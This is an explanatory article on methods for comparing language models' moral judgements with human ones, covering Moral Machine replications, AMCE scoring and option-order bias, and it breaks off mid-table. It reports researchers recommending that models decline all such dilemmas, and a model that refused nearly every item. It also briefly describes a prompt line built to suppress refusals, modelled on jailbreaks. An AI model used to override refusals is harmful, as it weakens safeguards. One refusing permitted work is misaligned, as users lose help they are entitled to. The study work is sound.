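# Methodological Standards for Comparing the Moral Judgements of Language Models and Humans

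## What is compared, and how agreement is scored

A language model is a computer program that writes text in small pieces, computing each from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Many people now ask these models questions that involve morality, and some engineers want to use them in machines that may have to choose who is harmed, such as self-driving cars. Researchers have therefore begun to compare the models' moral judgements with those of humans. The usual method, taken from psychology, is to ask both the same question and measure how closely their answers agree.

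Most such studies follow the same sequence. The researchers write a scenario, often a dilemma in which every available action hurts someone. They place it in a prompt, the full text the model receives, along with instructions and answer options. The model returns an answer, and the researchers code it, turning a sentence such as "I would choose Case 2" into an entry in a table. They reduce thousands of entries to a few numbers, do the same with a set of human answers, and measure the difference between the two. Finally, they state a conclusion in words, for instance that the model is "aligned" with human morality. An error at any step carries through to that conclusion, and readers cannot detect it from the final number.

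### The Moral Machine, for people and for models

In June 2016 researchers opened the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In every dilemma, the car's brakes have failed, and one group dies if it stays on course while another dies if it swerves. Visitors see both outcomes as pictures and click on the one they judge preferable.

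Software randomly generated the dilemmas from nine attributes. Six concern the two groups: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or elderly, higher or lower social status, fit or less fit, female or male. The other three concern the situation: whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car must swerve to spare them. Each session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities. Because several attributes vary at once, estimating how much each one influenced visitors' choices takes many clicks.

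Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, applied the design to four models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, PaLM 2 from Google and Llama 2 from Meta. Takemoto generated 50,000 dilemmas and described each in two paragraphs. GPT-4 received only 10,000 of them because of cost. In one example, the car drives on in Case 1 and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red. In Case 2, it swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Takemoto prompted the models to choose either "Case 1" or "Case 2".

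The human visitors had done a slightly different task. They looked at pictures, could click to see a written description, and answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The models received a full description every time and were prompted to choose the case that "is better for autonomous driving".

### Why one prompt can get two answers

A model can answer the same question differently each time because its replies are sampled. At every step it computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If a prompt gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.7 and "Case 2" a probability of 0.3, about seven in ten runs of the same prompt will return Case 1 and three will return Case 2. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even, while lowering it favours the likelier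 tokens. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at a temperature of zero the software should, in theory, always take the most probable token.

Longer answers leave more room for divergence between runs. Each token constrains the ones after it, so at any temperature above zero, two runs that differ early can end in contradictory verdicts on the same question. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this point in arguing that model outputs differ from human assertions.

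Even temperature zero does not remove all variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they add. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Such a difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal probability the model picks.

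*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much outputs vary when exactly the same prompt is repeated. At temperature zero, the number of distinct outputs was about 24% of the number of runs for one small OpenAI model and 9% for a small Llama model. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. These figures count any change of wording, so they probably overstate how often a moral choice would change.

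Researchers cannot always control a model's temperature. GPT-5 does not let users choose it, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes, and Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the parameter, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. With these models, researchers can only measure how much the answers vary by sending the same prompt many times.

Takemoto left the temperature at each model's default and took one answer per dilemma. Random variation in the answers mostly cancels out over tens of thousands of dilemmas, so it has little effect on the averages. But a model might answer the same dilemma differently on another run, so no single answer in the data can be treated as "the model's answer" to that dilemma. Averaging also does not remove a bias that works in the same direction on every run, such as a tendency to pick whichever case comes first.

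### From choices to the average marginal component effect

*Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) shows how Takemoto coded the answers. Each dilemma becomes two rows, one for each group of characters, and a column headed "Saved" holds a 1 for the group spared and a 0 for the other. Takemoto discarded any answer that did not clearly pick a case. That removed about 5% of answers for the two GPT models, 20% for Llama 2 and almost none for PaLM 2. Takemoto left out a larger version of Llama 2 that gave almost no valid answers.

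The summary statistic is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, introduced it for surveys in which people choose between alternatives, such as election candidates, that differ in several randomly varied attributes at once. The AMCE is the average change in the probability of a choice when one attribute changes and the others stay as they are. In symbols, for age:

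AMCE = E[ Y(young, A) − Y(elderly, A) ]

Y is 1 if the choice spares the group and 0 otherwise. A is everything else that varies in the dilemma, and E is the average over respondents and all values of A, with each value weighted by its frequency in the design. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still gives essentially this definition.

An invented set of eight answers shows the arithmetic.

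| Dilemma | Dies if the car stays | Dies if the car swerves | Choice | Group spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elderly | Young | Stay | Young |
| 2 | Elderly | Young | Stay | Young |
| 3 | Elderly | Young | Stay | Young |
| 4 | Elderly | Young | Stay | Young |
| 5 | Young | Elderly | Swerve | Young |
| 6 | Young | Elderly | Swerve | Young |
| 7 | Young | Elderly | Stay | Elderly |
| 8 | Young | Elderly | Stay | Elderly |

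The choices spare the young group in six of the eight dilemmas (0.75) and the elderly group in two (0.25), so the AMCE for age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The car stays on course in six dilemmas and swerves in two, so the AMCE for inaction is also 0.50. The AMCE for age averages two quite different patterns. In the first four dilemmas the young always survive, an effect of 1.0. In the last four, where saving them requires a swerve, they survive half the time, an effect of zero.

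Among human visitors, Awad and colleagues found an AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young. Since a young group always faced an older one, people spared the younger side in roughly three dilemmas out of four. In their supplement, they explain that adding an equal proportion of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would be expected to halve the effect for age and for four other attributes. This would happen without any change in people's moral views. Two AMCEs are therefore comparable only if they come from the same mix of dilemmas.

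The calculation also assumes that the order of the two options does not affect the choice. Awad and colleagues had randomised which outcome appeared on the left, so they could test this by computing the AMCEs separately for left-hand and right-hand outcomes. The two sets were very similar. Takemoto's article describes no such check for the models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* later used Takemoto's dilemmas to examine how robust the models' answers are.

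Political scientists disagree about what an AMCE tells us even when every assumption holds. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that it can point the opposite way from the majority's preference. For example, three of five respondents might favour pedestrians over passengers, but only as a tie-breaker that matters in one dilemma out of ten, so each has an individual effect of +0.1. If the other two save passengers every time, each has an effect of −1.0. The average is then −0.34, which favours passengers, though most of the group would rather save pedestrians. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, accept this but defend the measure because it combines the direction of preferences with their intensity. In elections, this gives the effect of an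 attribute on a candidate's expected vote share. The defence is a good one for elections, but it less obviously carries over to ethics, where a reader who hears that "humans prefer to spare pedestrians" will probably take it to mean that most of them do.

### What Takemoto concluded

Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each model and compared them with the nine human ones. Most of the models, like the human visitors, favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people, while Llama 2 was close to neutral between humans and pets and preferred passengers to pedestrians. Takemoto summarised the differences as the Euclidean distance between each model's nine AMCEs and the human ones, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The two GPT models were closest to the human values and PaLM 2 was furthest away. bin Ahmad and Takemoto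 (2024) later extended the comparison to 52 models, and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distance.

Takemoto also observed that the models' preferences were often stronger than the human ones, and suggested that models might make "more uncompromising decisions". There are at least two more mundane explanations. The human figures average over some 2.3 million people who disagree with one another, which pulls the figures towards zero, whereas each model is in effect a single respondent. Awad and colleagues also reported larger effects among visitors who opened the written description than among those who saw only the pictures. The models always had the description, so some of the gap may come from the format.

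### Other scores, and what each one misses

Distance between preference vectors is one of several common scores. It has no natural threshold for "close", and it can rank a model that reverses a human preference above one that shares it. For example, the human AMCE for inaction is 0.06. On that attribute, a model at −0.10 is 0.16 from the human value and a model at 0.30 is 0.24 from it, so the model with the opposite preference counts as the better match.

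Percentage agreement is a simpler measure. It is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer as the human majority. With two options and evenly balanced answers, guessing would score about 50%. A question on which people split 51 to 49 also counts the same as one on which they are nearly unanimous.

When people and models rate actions on a scale, such as 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), researchers often average the human ratings for each scenario, do the same for the model, and correlate the two lists. The correlation measures whether the ratings rise and fall together, but not whether they are at the same level. If people on average rate three actions 2, 3 and 5 and a model rates them 4, 5 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, even though the model is more lenient by two points on every action.

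The last common score compares whole distributions of answers. Suppose that 60% of people choose Case 1 and 40% choose Case 2, while repeated runs of a model return Case 1 every time. This counts as a match under percentage agreement, but a standard distance between distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap counts against the model if it is supposed to reproduce human disagreement, but not if it is supposed to give the answer most people favour. Researchers therefore have to decide which of the two they are testing before they choose a score.

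### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if the same question gets the same answer each time, and valid if it measures what the researchers say it measures. A model that answers "Case 1" to every dilemma is perfectly reliable, but its answers are not a valid measure of how it weighs age, number or law.

An average can stay steady across repeated runs even when individual answers change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran GPT-5 three times on one software task. Its success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of correct results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 items. The Moral Machine does not show how consistently people or models answer the same dilemma, because a visitor was extremely unlikely to see the same dilemma twice and Takemoto presented each one to a model only once.

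Validity is the harder problem, and it affects the human data as well. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that people appeared to want to treat lives unequally by age, sex or status because the dilemmas forced them to choose one group. Takemoto acknowledges the criticism and adds that many participants chose a neutral option when one was available. If Bigman and Gray are right, the 39 million responses are a very precise measure of something other than what the public wants from self-driving cars, and a model's agreement with them would not show that it shares the public's preferences.

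### Three claims that one score can seem to support

A good agreement score can show that a model's answers resemble those of a particular group of people on particular questions in a particular format. This is the weakest conclusion a study can draw. A stronger one is that the model has stable moral preferences. A preference for saving the young, for example, should persist when the order of the cases or the wording of the question changes, so a study has to make such changes to test for it. The strongest claim is that the model judges for moral reasons, meaning that it gives its answer because of the considerations that make the answer right. Researchers call this moral competence, as distinct from moral performance, and an agreement score alone cannot show it.

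Reports can easily confuse resemblance to people's choices with agreement with moral principles. Scimex's *How does AI respond to ethical dilemmas?*, a press summary of Takemoto's study, said that the models' decisions generally "align closely with human moral principles" and gave sparing females over males as an example. Takemoto's article treats that same preference as a conflict with established norms of equal treatment. The data measure how closely the models' decisions resembled the choices visitors clicked.

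Takemoto asked one model, PaLM 2, follow-up questions about dilemmas in which it had saved the smaller of two groups. PaLM 2 often explained that this choice would result in fewer deaths, and it often gave the same explanation when the groups were equal in size. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, so these replies do not show how PaLM 2 reached its answers. But they make it hard to interpret its AMCE for number as a moral view that smaller groups deserve saving, because the model may have miscounted.

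## How option order and labels produced false moral preferences

In April 2025 Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg of Saarland University in Germany published *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They repeated Takemoto's Moral Machine study to test whether its results held when the prompt changed slightly. In the open models they tested, the results mostly did not hold. While looking for the reason, they found an error in the program that had generated the scenarios.

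### The replication and a puzzle

They began with the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They generated 50,000 dilemmas with Takemoto's program, made only minor changes to the prompt and set the temperature to 0.6. The model gave valid answers to 79.77% of the dilemmas, with 21,138 for Case 1 and 18,747 for Case 2 (53% to 47%).

A second team obtained AMCEs virtually identical to Takemoto's. Llama 2 again appeared to favour larger groups, the elderly, people of high status, the fit, males, people crossing illegally, passengers, and swerving over staying on course. The team used the same program and nearly the same prompt, so it would have reproduced any fault in them. Its agreement with Takemoto therefore supports the result less than a replication usually would.

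Oh and Demberg then presented the same dilemmas in three other ways. If a dilemma's two outcomes are x and y, the original prompt lists x first as "Case 1" and y second as "Case 2".

- With reversed labels, x still comes first but is now "Case 2", and y follows as "Case 1".
- With reversed content, "Case 1" comes first as usual but now contains y, and "Case 2" contains x.
- With letters, x is "(A)" and y is "(B)", and nothing else changes.

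If a model chooses based on who lives and who dies, changing the order or labels of the options should not change its choices, but Llama 2's choices did change. When the labels were reversed, it strongly preferred "Case 1", regardless of what that case contained. When the options were labelled with letters, it almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences changed direction.

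A model that always picks "(B)" is ignoring the content, so its AMCEs should be close to zero. In the run with letters, however, the AMCEs were large and statistically significant, which made Oh and Demberg suspect that the scenarios themselves were unbalanced.

### The fault in the scenario generator

Takemoto had released the program that generated the dilemmas with *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models*, so they could check it. The program did not split the two sides of each comparison evenly between Case 1 and Case 2. In the dilemmas about group size, the outcome that spared more people was Case 1 in 6,256 and Case 2 in 2,086.

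A respondent who always picks the first option without reading it would spare the larger group in 75% of those dilemmas and the smaller group in 25%, which gives an AMCE of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. That is about as strong as the human visitors' preference for saving the young, but it reflects no view about how many people to save. If each group came first in half the dilemmas, the same respondent would score 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

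Five other attributes had the same skew. The table gives the counts Oh and Demberg reported and the AMCE those counts would produce for a respondent who always picks Case 1. The last column repeats the calculation for the scenarios they generated after correcting the program.

| Outcome spares | Times it was Case 1 | Times it was Case 2 | AMCE from always picking Case 1 | Same, after the correction |
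|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 6,256 | 2,086 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Pets | 6,278 | 2,039 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| The elderly | 6,385 | 2,071 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| High status | 6,237 | 2,070 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| The fit | 6,109 | 2,094 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Males | 6,249 | 2,126 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The problem was worse for two more attributes. In all 24,831 comparisons of passengers with pedestrians, passengers were always in the same case and pedestrians in the other. The positions were also fixed in all 24,805 comparisons of swerving with staying on course. Always picking Case 1 would therefore give an AMCE of 1.0 or −1.0 on these attributes, and no later analysis could separate a preference for passengers from a preference for a case position. Only legal crossing was unaffected, because lawful and unlawful pedestrians were about equally common within each case.

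Most respondents lean towards one option without always picking it. For a respondent whose lean has nothing to do with the content, the false preference is

AMCE = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

where p is the share of dilemmas in which a given side comes first and q is the share of answers that pick the first option. With p at 0.75 and q at 1, the result is the 0.50 above. With q close to 0, as in the run where Llama 2 kept choosing "(B)", it is about −0.50. This accounts for the puzzle: the model was ignoring the content, and the generator converted its fixed habit into a set of moral preferences.

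Oh and Demberg explain Llama 2's preferences under the original prompt in the same way, on the grounds that it predominantly chose Case 1. But it did so in only 53% of valid answers. If that lean were spread evenly over the dilemmas, it would give an AMCE of 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, which is far too small to produce a marked preference. The lean may have been much stronger in some kinds of dilemma than in others, but the overall split would hide this, so it cannot show that the fault produced Takemoto's results for Llama 2. Running models on balanced scenarios is a better test.

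### The rerun on balanced scenarios

Oh and Demberg changed the program so that each side of a comparison was equally likely to come first or second, then ran eight models on the new scenarios. GPT-4 again received only 10,000 scenarios, and the others received 50,000.

Two of the eight were versions of OLMo, an open model. Developers had trained one on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and the other on human choices between pairs of answers (direct preference optimisation). Most of their AMCEs were close to zero, even though the first version picked Case 2 in 99.04% of dilemmas and the second in 95.79%. The balanced scenarios cancelled out this habit, which would have looked like a set of strong moral views on the old scenarios.

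Oh and Demberg report one exception, a "marked preference" in both versions for saving passengers over pedestrians. When the first version picked Case 1 in such a dilemma, it saved the passengers all 237 times. The second saved them 296 times out of 298. But these are a few hundred choices among about 25,000 dilemmas of that type. By themselves they would give an AMCE of only about 0.02, so they are weak evidence that OLMo favours passengers.

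The larger models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) kept some preferences. These models were more consistent on several attributes and divided their choices more evenly between the cases. Many of their preferences differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported, and they showed no clear preference on fitness or swerving. The correction to the program is probably not the only reason for the difference, because Oh and Demberg ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, whereas Takemoto had left each at its default.

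GPT-4 still favoured Case 2, choosing it in 59.38% of the balanced dilemmas and Case 1 in 32.77%. A respondent judging by content alone would choose each about equally often. If GPT-4 favoured Case 2 as strongly in the original scenarios, the resulting error, calculated with the formula above, would be about 0.14 for group size and about 0.29 for the attributes tied completely to one case. Errors of that size would not reverse a very strong preference, such as GPT-4's for humans over pets, but they could create or hide a mild one.

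### Sixteen versions of the same question

Balancing removes the effect of the slots from the averages, but it does not show whether a model would give the same answer to a particular dilemma if the template or labels changed. To test that, Oh and Demberg gave four open models the balanced dilemmas in 16 prompts, which combined eight templates with two pairs of labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

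Three of the templates were the original and the two reversals. Two others separated the instructions from the scenarios with a pair of vertical bars or three hash signs. One turned the instruction to respond with one word into a question, "Can you respond with one word only?" Another asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving", which arguably changes the question. The last added the sentence "Never ever start your response with 'I'", because refusals usually began "I cannot choose". Oh and Demberg call this template jailbreaking, after the attacks on models' safety training that inspired it.

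They then computed flip rates, the share of items on which the model chose a different outcome than it had under the original prompt. A model that moves from "Case 1" to "Case 2" when the contents change places has therefore not flipped. The average flip rate was 48% with "Case" labels and 58% with letters for Llama 2 7B, 20% and 41% for Mistral 7B, 34% and 42% for Llama 3 8B, and 16% and 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

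Llama 2's flip rate was sometimes much higher than the 50% expected from a coin toss. It was 97% when the prompt labelled the options with letters and included the jailbreaking sentence. Many of the model's answers to that prompt were invalid, but every valid one was "(B)", whereas it had mostly answered "Case 1" to the original prompt. These opposite habits therefore looked like a near-total change in its moral preferences.

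The two reversals also help identify what a model's choices depend on. The first three rows below show imaginary respondents, and the rest show flip rates measured with "Case" labels.

| Respondent | Labels reversed | Content reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the content | 0% | 0% |
| Always picks the same position | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the same label | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% |
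| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% |

The table suggests that Mistral mainly chose by position, although Oh and Demberg conclude from its results that it prefers a specific label. Mistral rarely switched to the other outcome when only the labels changed, but usually did when the outcomes changed places. A model that preferred a specific label would have switched often in both cases.

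Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 70B fit none of the three patterns, since they flipped more often when the labels were reversed than when the content was. Starting the list with "Case 2" may have disrupted their answers. Oh and Demberg did not try putting y first as "Case 2" and then x as "Case 1", which would have helped here because it moves each outcome without changing its label.

### How often all sixteen answers agreed

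The study's best-known result is the share of dilemmas on which each model chose the same outcome under all 16 prompts. It was 0% for Llama 2 7B, 0.01% for Mistral 7B (five of 50,000 dilemmas), 1.28% for Llama 3 8B and 12.61% for Llama 3.1 70B.

These numbers are low partly because unanimity across sixteen prompts is a strict test. Sixteen coin tosses all land the same way about 0.003% of the time, so the two larger models were far more consistent than chance. But a respondent who gives their usual answer 88% of the time, independently on each prompt, would be unanimous on only about 13% of dilemmas. More prompts would lower that share further, even if the respondent were just as consistent on each one. A unanimity rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the number of prompts, and the rates for individual prompts are easier to interpret.

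Unanimity measured across all dilemmas could also fail to show that a model is consistent about one consideration and inconsistent about the rest. To check, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 dilemmas for each of six attributes, in which the two groups differed only in that attribute. They compared three answers to each dilemma, one under the original prompt and one under a variant with each of the two kinds of label. Any disagreement among the three counted as a flip. These flip rates are averages over the seven variants.

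| Groups differ only in | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 73% | 30% | 45% | 22% |
| Species | 88% | 36% | 56% | 16% |
| Social status | 51% | 47% | 59% | 45% |
| Age | 90% | 56% | 54% | 59% |
| Fitness | 82% | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| Gender | 80% | 66% | 67% | 70% |

Llama 3 8B did better than guessing on every attribute, though not by much on gender. Oh and Demberg judge that it cannot reliably distinguish the two sides on any attribute, because its disagreement rates are mostly around 50%. That is the chance rate for comparing two answers, but with three answers, guessing would produce a disagreement 75% of the time.

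Llama 3.1 70B was much steadier when choosing between humans and pets (species) or between more and fewer lives (number). Nearly half of its flips on these choices came from reversing the labels, one of the seven variants, which produced flip rates of 54% for species and 73% for number. Without that variant, the average flip rates would be about 10% and 14%. The model seems to have a real tendency to save humans and larger groups, which an unusual format can disrupt.

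The high rates for gender do not necessarily indicate a flaw in a model. Someone who thinks it makes no difference whether a man or a woman dies still has to choose a case when the prompt requires one, and may as well choose the first. Similarly, if a model has no preference between the two groups, small features of the prompt will determine its answer.

### A task with an obviously right answer

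The models' answers may have been unstable because the models could not follow the instructions or understand the format, not because of anything to do with ethics. Oh and Demberg tested this with a control task in which one option was plainly better. In one example, the car either drives on and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman (Case 1) or swerves and kills nobody (Case 2). The better option came first in about half the items, and the 16 prompts were the same as before.

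In the control, the right answer was an outcome in which everyone lived. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 99.35% of the time on average with "Case" labels and 94.12% with letters. Llama 3 8B averaged 94% and 91%, and Mistral 88% and 81%. These results rule out the explanation that the models, especially Llama 3.1 70B, simply could not follow the instructions. The same wording and labels that changed their answers to dilemmas seldom led them to a wrong answer in the control.

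Llama 2 chose to avoid a pointless death 90% of the time on average with "Case" labels but 51% with letters, which is no better than guessing. When the prompt used letters and included the jailbreaking sentence, it answered "(B)" 99.89% of the time. We therefore cannot infer anything about its values from its answers to dilemmas in that format.

The control was also much easier than the dilemmas in ways unrelated to morality. It described one group and two possible fates, so a model could get it right by avoiding the option with the word "death". A dilemma required keeping track of two groups, each of which died in one case and survived in the other. A model that mixed up the groups would do well on the control and badly on the dilemmas. Oh and Demberg attribute the larger models' failures to an inability to represent moral values or weigh them against each other, but the control does not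 rule out the possibility that the models mixed up the groups.

Prompt format affected accuracy even on the control items, which had an obvious answer. Llama 3.1 70B answered only 64.52% of them correctly under all 16 prompts, and the other three models between 4% and 27%. The largest model did worst when "(B)" came before "(A)", with accuracy falling to 79%. That order also lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy to 48%, but raised Llama 2's from 53% to 93%. Oh and Demberg suggest that the larger models' training data may never have listed options in that order, while for Llama 2 the order may have disrupted a tendency to answer "(B)" and shifted its attention to the content.

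### What Oh and Demberg recommend

Their recommendations to researchers come to four:

1. Counterbalance the conditions when generating the scenarios, as experimenters do with human participants, so that a preference for one position cannot bias the result.
2. Keep the data balanced across the labels, especially in multiple-choice designs.
3. For difficult tasks, test more than one formulation of the prompt, and report how robust the results are across a variety of prompts.
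4. Evaluate robustness and reliability before exploring a model's behaviour and drawing conclusions from it. This can mean changing the prompt in ways that should not alter its meaning, or using measures of performance other than accuracy.

They also think a model should ideally decline to choose in such dilemmas and warn the user that it cannot answer, because they believe current models cannot do complex moral reasoning.

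Counterbalancing is easy to do, and the paper's own data support the advice well. The advice on prompts is much less specific. It includes no number of variants, no method for deciding whether two prompts have the same meaning, and no threshold for how high a flip rate must be before a finding fails. It also omits repeating the same prompt, which affects how far the paper's own flip rates can be trusted. Without a run of the original prompt against itself, readers cannot tell how much of Llama 3.1 70B's 11% flip rate after the addition of two vertical bars comes from the bars and how much from chance.

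### How far the findings reach

Oh and Demberg write that previous conclusions about the moral judgements of language models "cannot be upheld". The evidence for this is strong for Llama 2 7B but weaker for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that Takemoto found closest to humans. Balancing the scenarios changed many but not all of those two models' preferences, and Oh and Demberg tried the 16 prompts only on open models. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the flip rates are mainly of historical interest. However, unbalanced options can produce false preferences in any respondent, including a person.

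Oh and Demberg also discarded invalid answers, following Takemoto, and did not count a change from an answer to a refusal as a flip. This makes the models look more consistent than they were. It also means that the flip rates may describe different sets of dilemmas from one prompt to the next, particularly for Llama 2. They excluded the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it almost always replied that it could not choose, even though they recommend that behaviour.

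They contrast the models with humans, whose values and opinions they expect to stay largely the same when the wording changes slightly. They did not give the 16 prompts to any people, so they have no human flip rate for comparison.

Researchers have continued to use Takemoto's scenarios. A month after the criticism appeared, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) reported results for 52 models, including the original four. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* followed in January 2026 with 75 model configurations. Both articles report generating scenarios by the earlier method, and neither describes balancing the two cases. The 2026 article cites Oh and Demberg only for the possibility that other prompts could give different numbers, and states that "directional trends" should "remain consistent".

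Its main finding is that the distance between a model's AMCEs and the human ones shrinks by about 21% with each tenfold increase in parameters. If the scenarios still had the old imbalance, part of that trend could have nothing to do with morality. A small model that mostly picks one case would get large false preferences, which would usually put it far from the human values, while a larger model whose choices depend on what the options say would not. The distance would then fall with size because position and label biases faded. The same process could explain why larger models' scores cluster more closely. In Oh and Demberg's data, the largest model was the steadiest on average, although Mistral 7B was steadier than the slightly larger Llama 3 8B. Rerunning the 75 configurations on balanced scenarios would show how much of the trend remains.

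## Controls for option order and labels

Oh and Demberg's correction balanced the Moral Machine scenarios as a set, which protects the averages from bias but doesn't show whether the answer to any single dilemma is biased. Researchers can choose among four main designs, and they can learn more from those that use more prompts per item.

| Design | Prompts per item | What it removes | What it cannot show |
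|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | Position bias in the averages, apart from chance imbalance | Which items depend on order |
| Balance across the item set | 1 | Position bias in the averages, if the bias is unrelated to content | Which items depend on order |
| Both orders of every item | 2 | Position bias in each item's result | Whether position or label caused the bias |
| Order crossed with label assignment and label set | 8 | Position and label bias in each item's result, with a separate estimate of each | Effects of wording, or of labels outside the two sets |

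### One order per item

*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) randomised the order of the options in 1,079 moral dilemmas, each with up to six possible actions. With that many items, chance spreads the options over the positions fairly evenly, but in a small study it may not. If a coin toss sets the order of each of 20 two-option dilemmas, there is about a one in four chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7. With a 13 to 7 split, a model that always picks the first option would get a false AMCE of 0.30. Researchers can avoid this without running more trials by assigning exactly half the items to each order, separately for every attribute they plan to analyse.

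Neither approach identifies the items on which order matters. Under random order, a model that always follows the content would choose the first option about half the time, and so would a model that picks the first option on half the items and the second on the rest, whatever their content. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, randomised the order of two options and found that 12 of 15 models chose the first between 45% and 58% of the time. These rates rule out a strong overall lean in one direction for those 12 models, but not strong leans in opposite directions on different items.

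A model can choose each option equally often and still have position bias, because biases toward different positions on different dilemmas can cancel out in the totals. *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023), an earlier study of moral dilemmas, found that its models chose each of three options about a third of the time. It inferred that they had no significant position bias and that shuffling the options was unlikely to change much. Establishing this would have required asking the same dilemmas again with the options in another order.

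### Both orders of every item

Let p1 be the probability that a model chooses option X when X comes first, and p2 the probability that it chooses X when X comes second. Then

stance = p1 + p2 − 1

position bias = p1 − p2

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. A positive stance favours X, and a positive bias favours whichever option comes first. If coming first raises the probability of a choice as much as coming second lowers it, the two shifts cancel in the sum, while the difference keeps the shifts and cancels the effect of the options' content. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses these two formulas for position and for several other features of the answer format.

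Two items can have the same stance for quite different reasons:

| Item | p1 | p2 | Stance | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Order-insensitive | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With the options in random order, the model would choose X 60% of the time on either item, so the two items would look identical. But someone who asks the order-sensitive question once will usually get X if X comes first and the alternative if X comes second.

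Estimating p1 and p2 for a single item takes repeated runs. With one run per order, the model would change its choice 66% of the time on the order-sensitive item, but also 48% of the time on the order-insensitive item, through random sampling alone. Counting changed answers therefore exaggerates the effect of order. Over many items, researchers can correct for this by subtracting the share on which the model picked the second-listed option both times from the share on which it picked the first-listed option both times. The expected difference is 0.60 for items like the order-sensitive one and zero for items like the order-insensitive one.

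*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models which of two situations was morally worse and presented every pair in both orders, which it describes as standard practice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between texts, one of them written by a model. Across 27 runs, the share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Averaged over both orders, such items pull the measured preference towards 50%. For example, if position decides 40% of items and models choose the model-written text 90% of the time on the rest, the measured preference is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%, which understates the 90% preference on items decided by content.

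A low average bias can also mislead, because order matters most where the model has little preference. Huang found this pattern in 1.35 million trials of 20 moral dilemmas with ten recent models, and describes it with a logistic curve. In the simplest version, the curve converts option X's lead over the other option into the probability that the model chooses X, and the order of the options raises or lowers that lead by 1. When the options are tied, the model chooses X with probability 0.73 in one order and 0.27 in the other, a position bias of 0.46. When X leads by 4, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, a bias of 0.04. Order shifts the lead equally in both cases, but the shift barely changes the probability when the model already strongly prefers X. A study made up of easy dilemmas would therefore report a small position bias even for a model whose preferences shift strongly with order.

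### Crossing order with labels

If "Case 1" always comes first, swapping the two outcomes changes both the position and the label of each. Averaging over the two orders cancels the position and label biases but cannot separate them. This is enough for researchers who only want to measure the stance. Those who want to predict responses in another format have to vary the labels independently of position, which adds the arrangement missing from Oh and Demberg's templates.

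Here is the order-sensitive item again, with the probability of choosing X in all four arrangements of the labels "A" and "B". The two new probabilities are invented.

| First line of the list | Second line of the list | Probability of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| A: X | B: Y | 0.9 |
| A: Y | B: X | 0.3 |
| B: X | A: Y | 0.7 |
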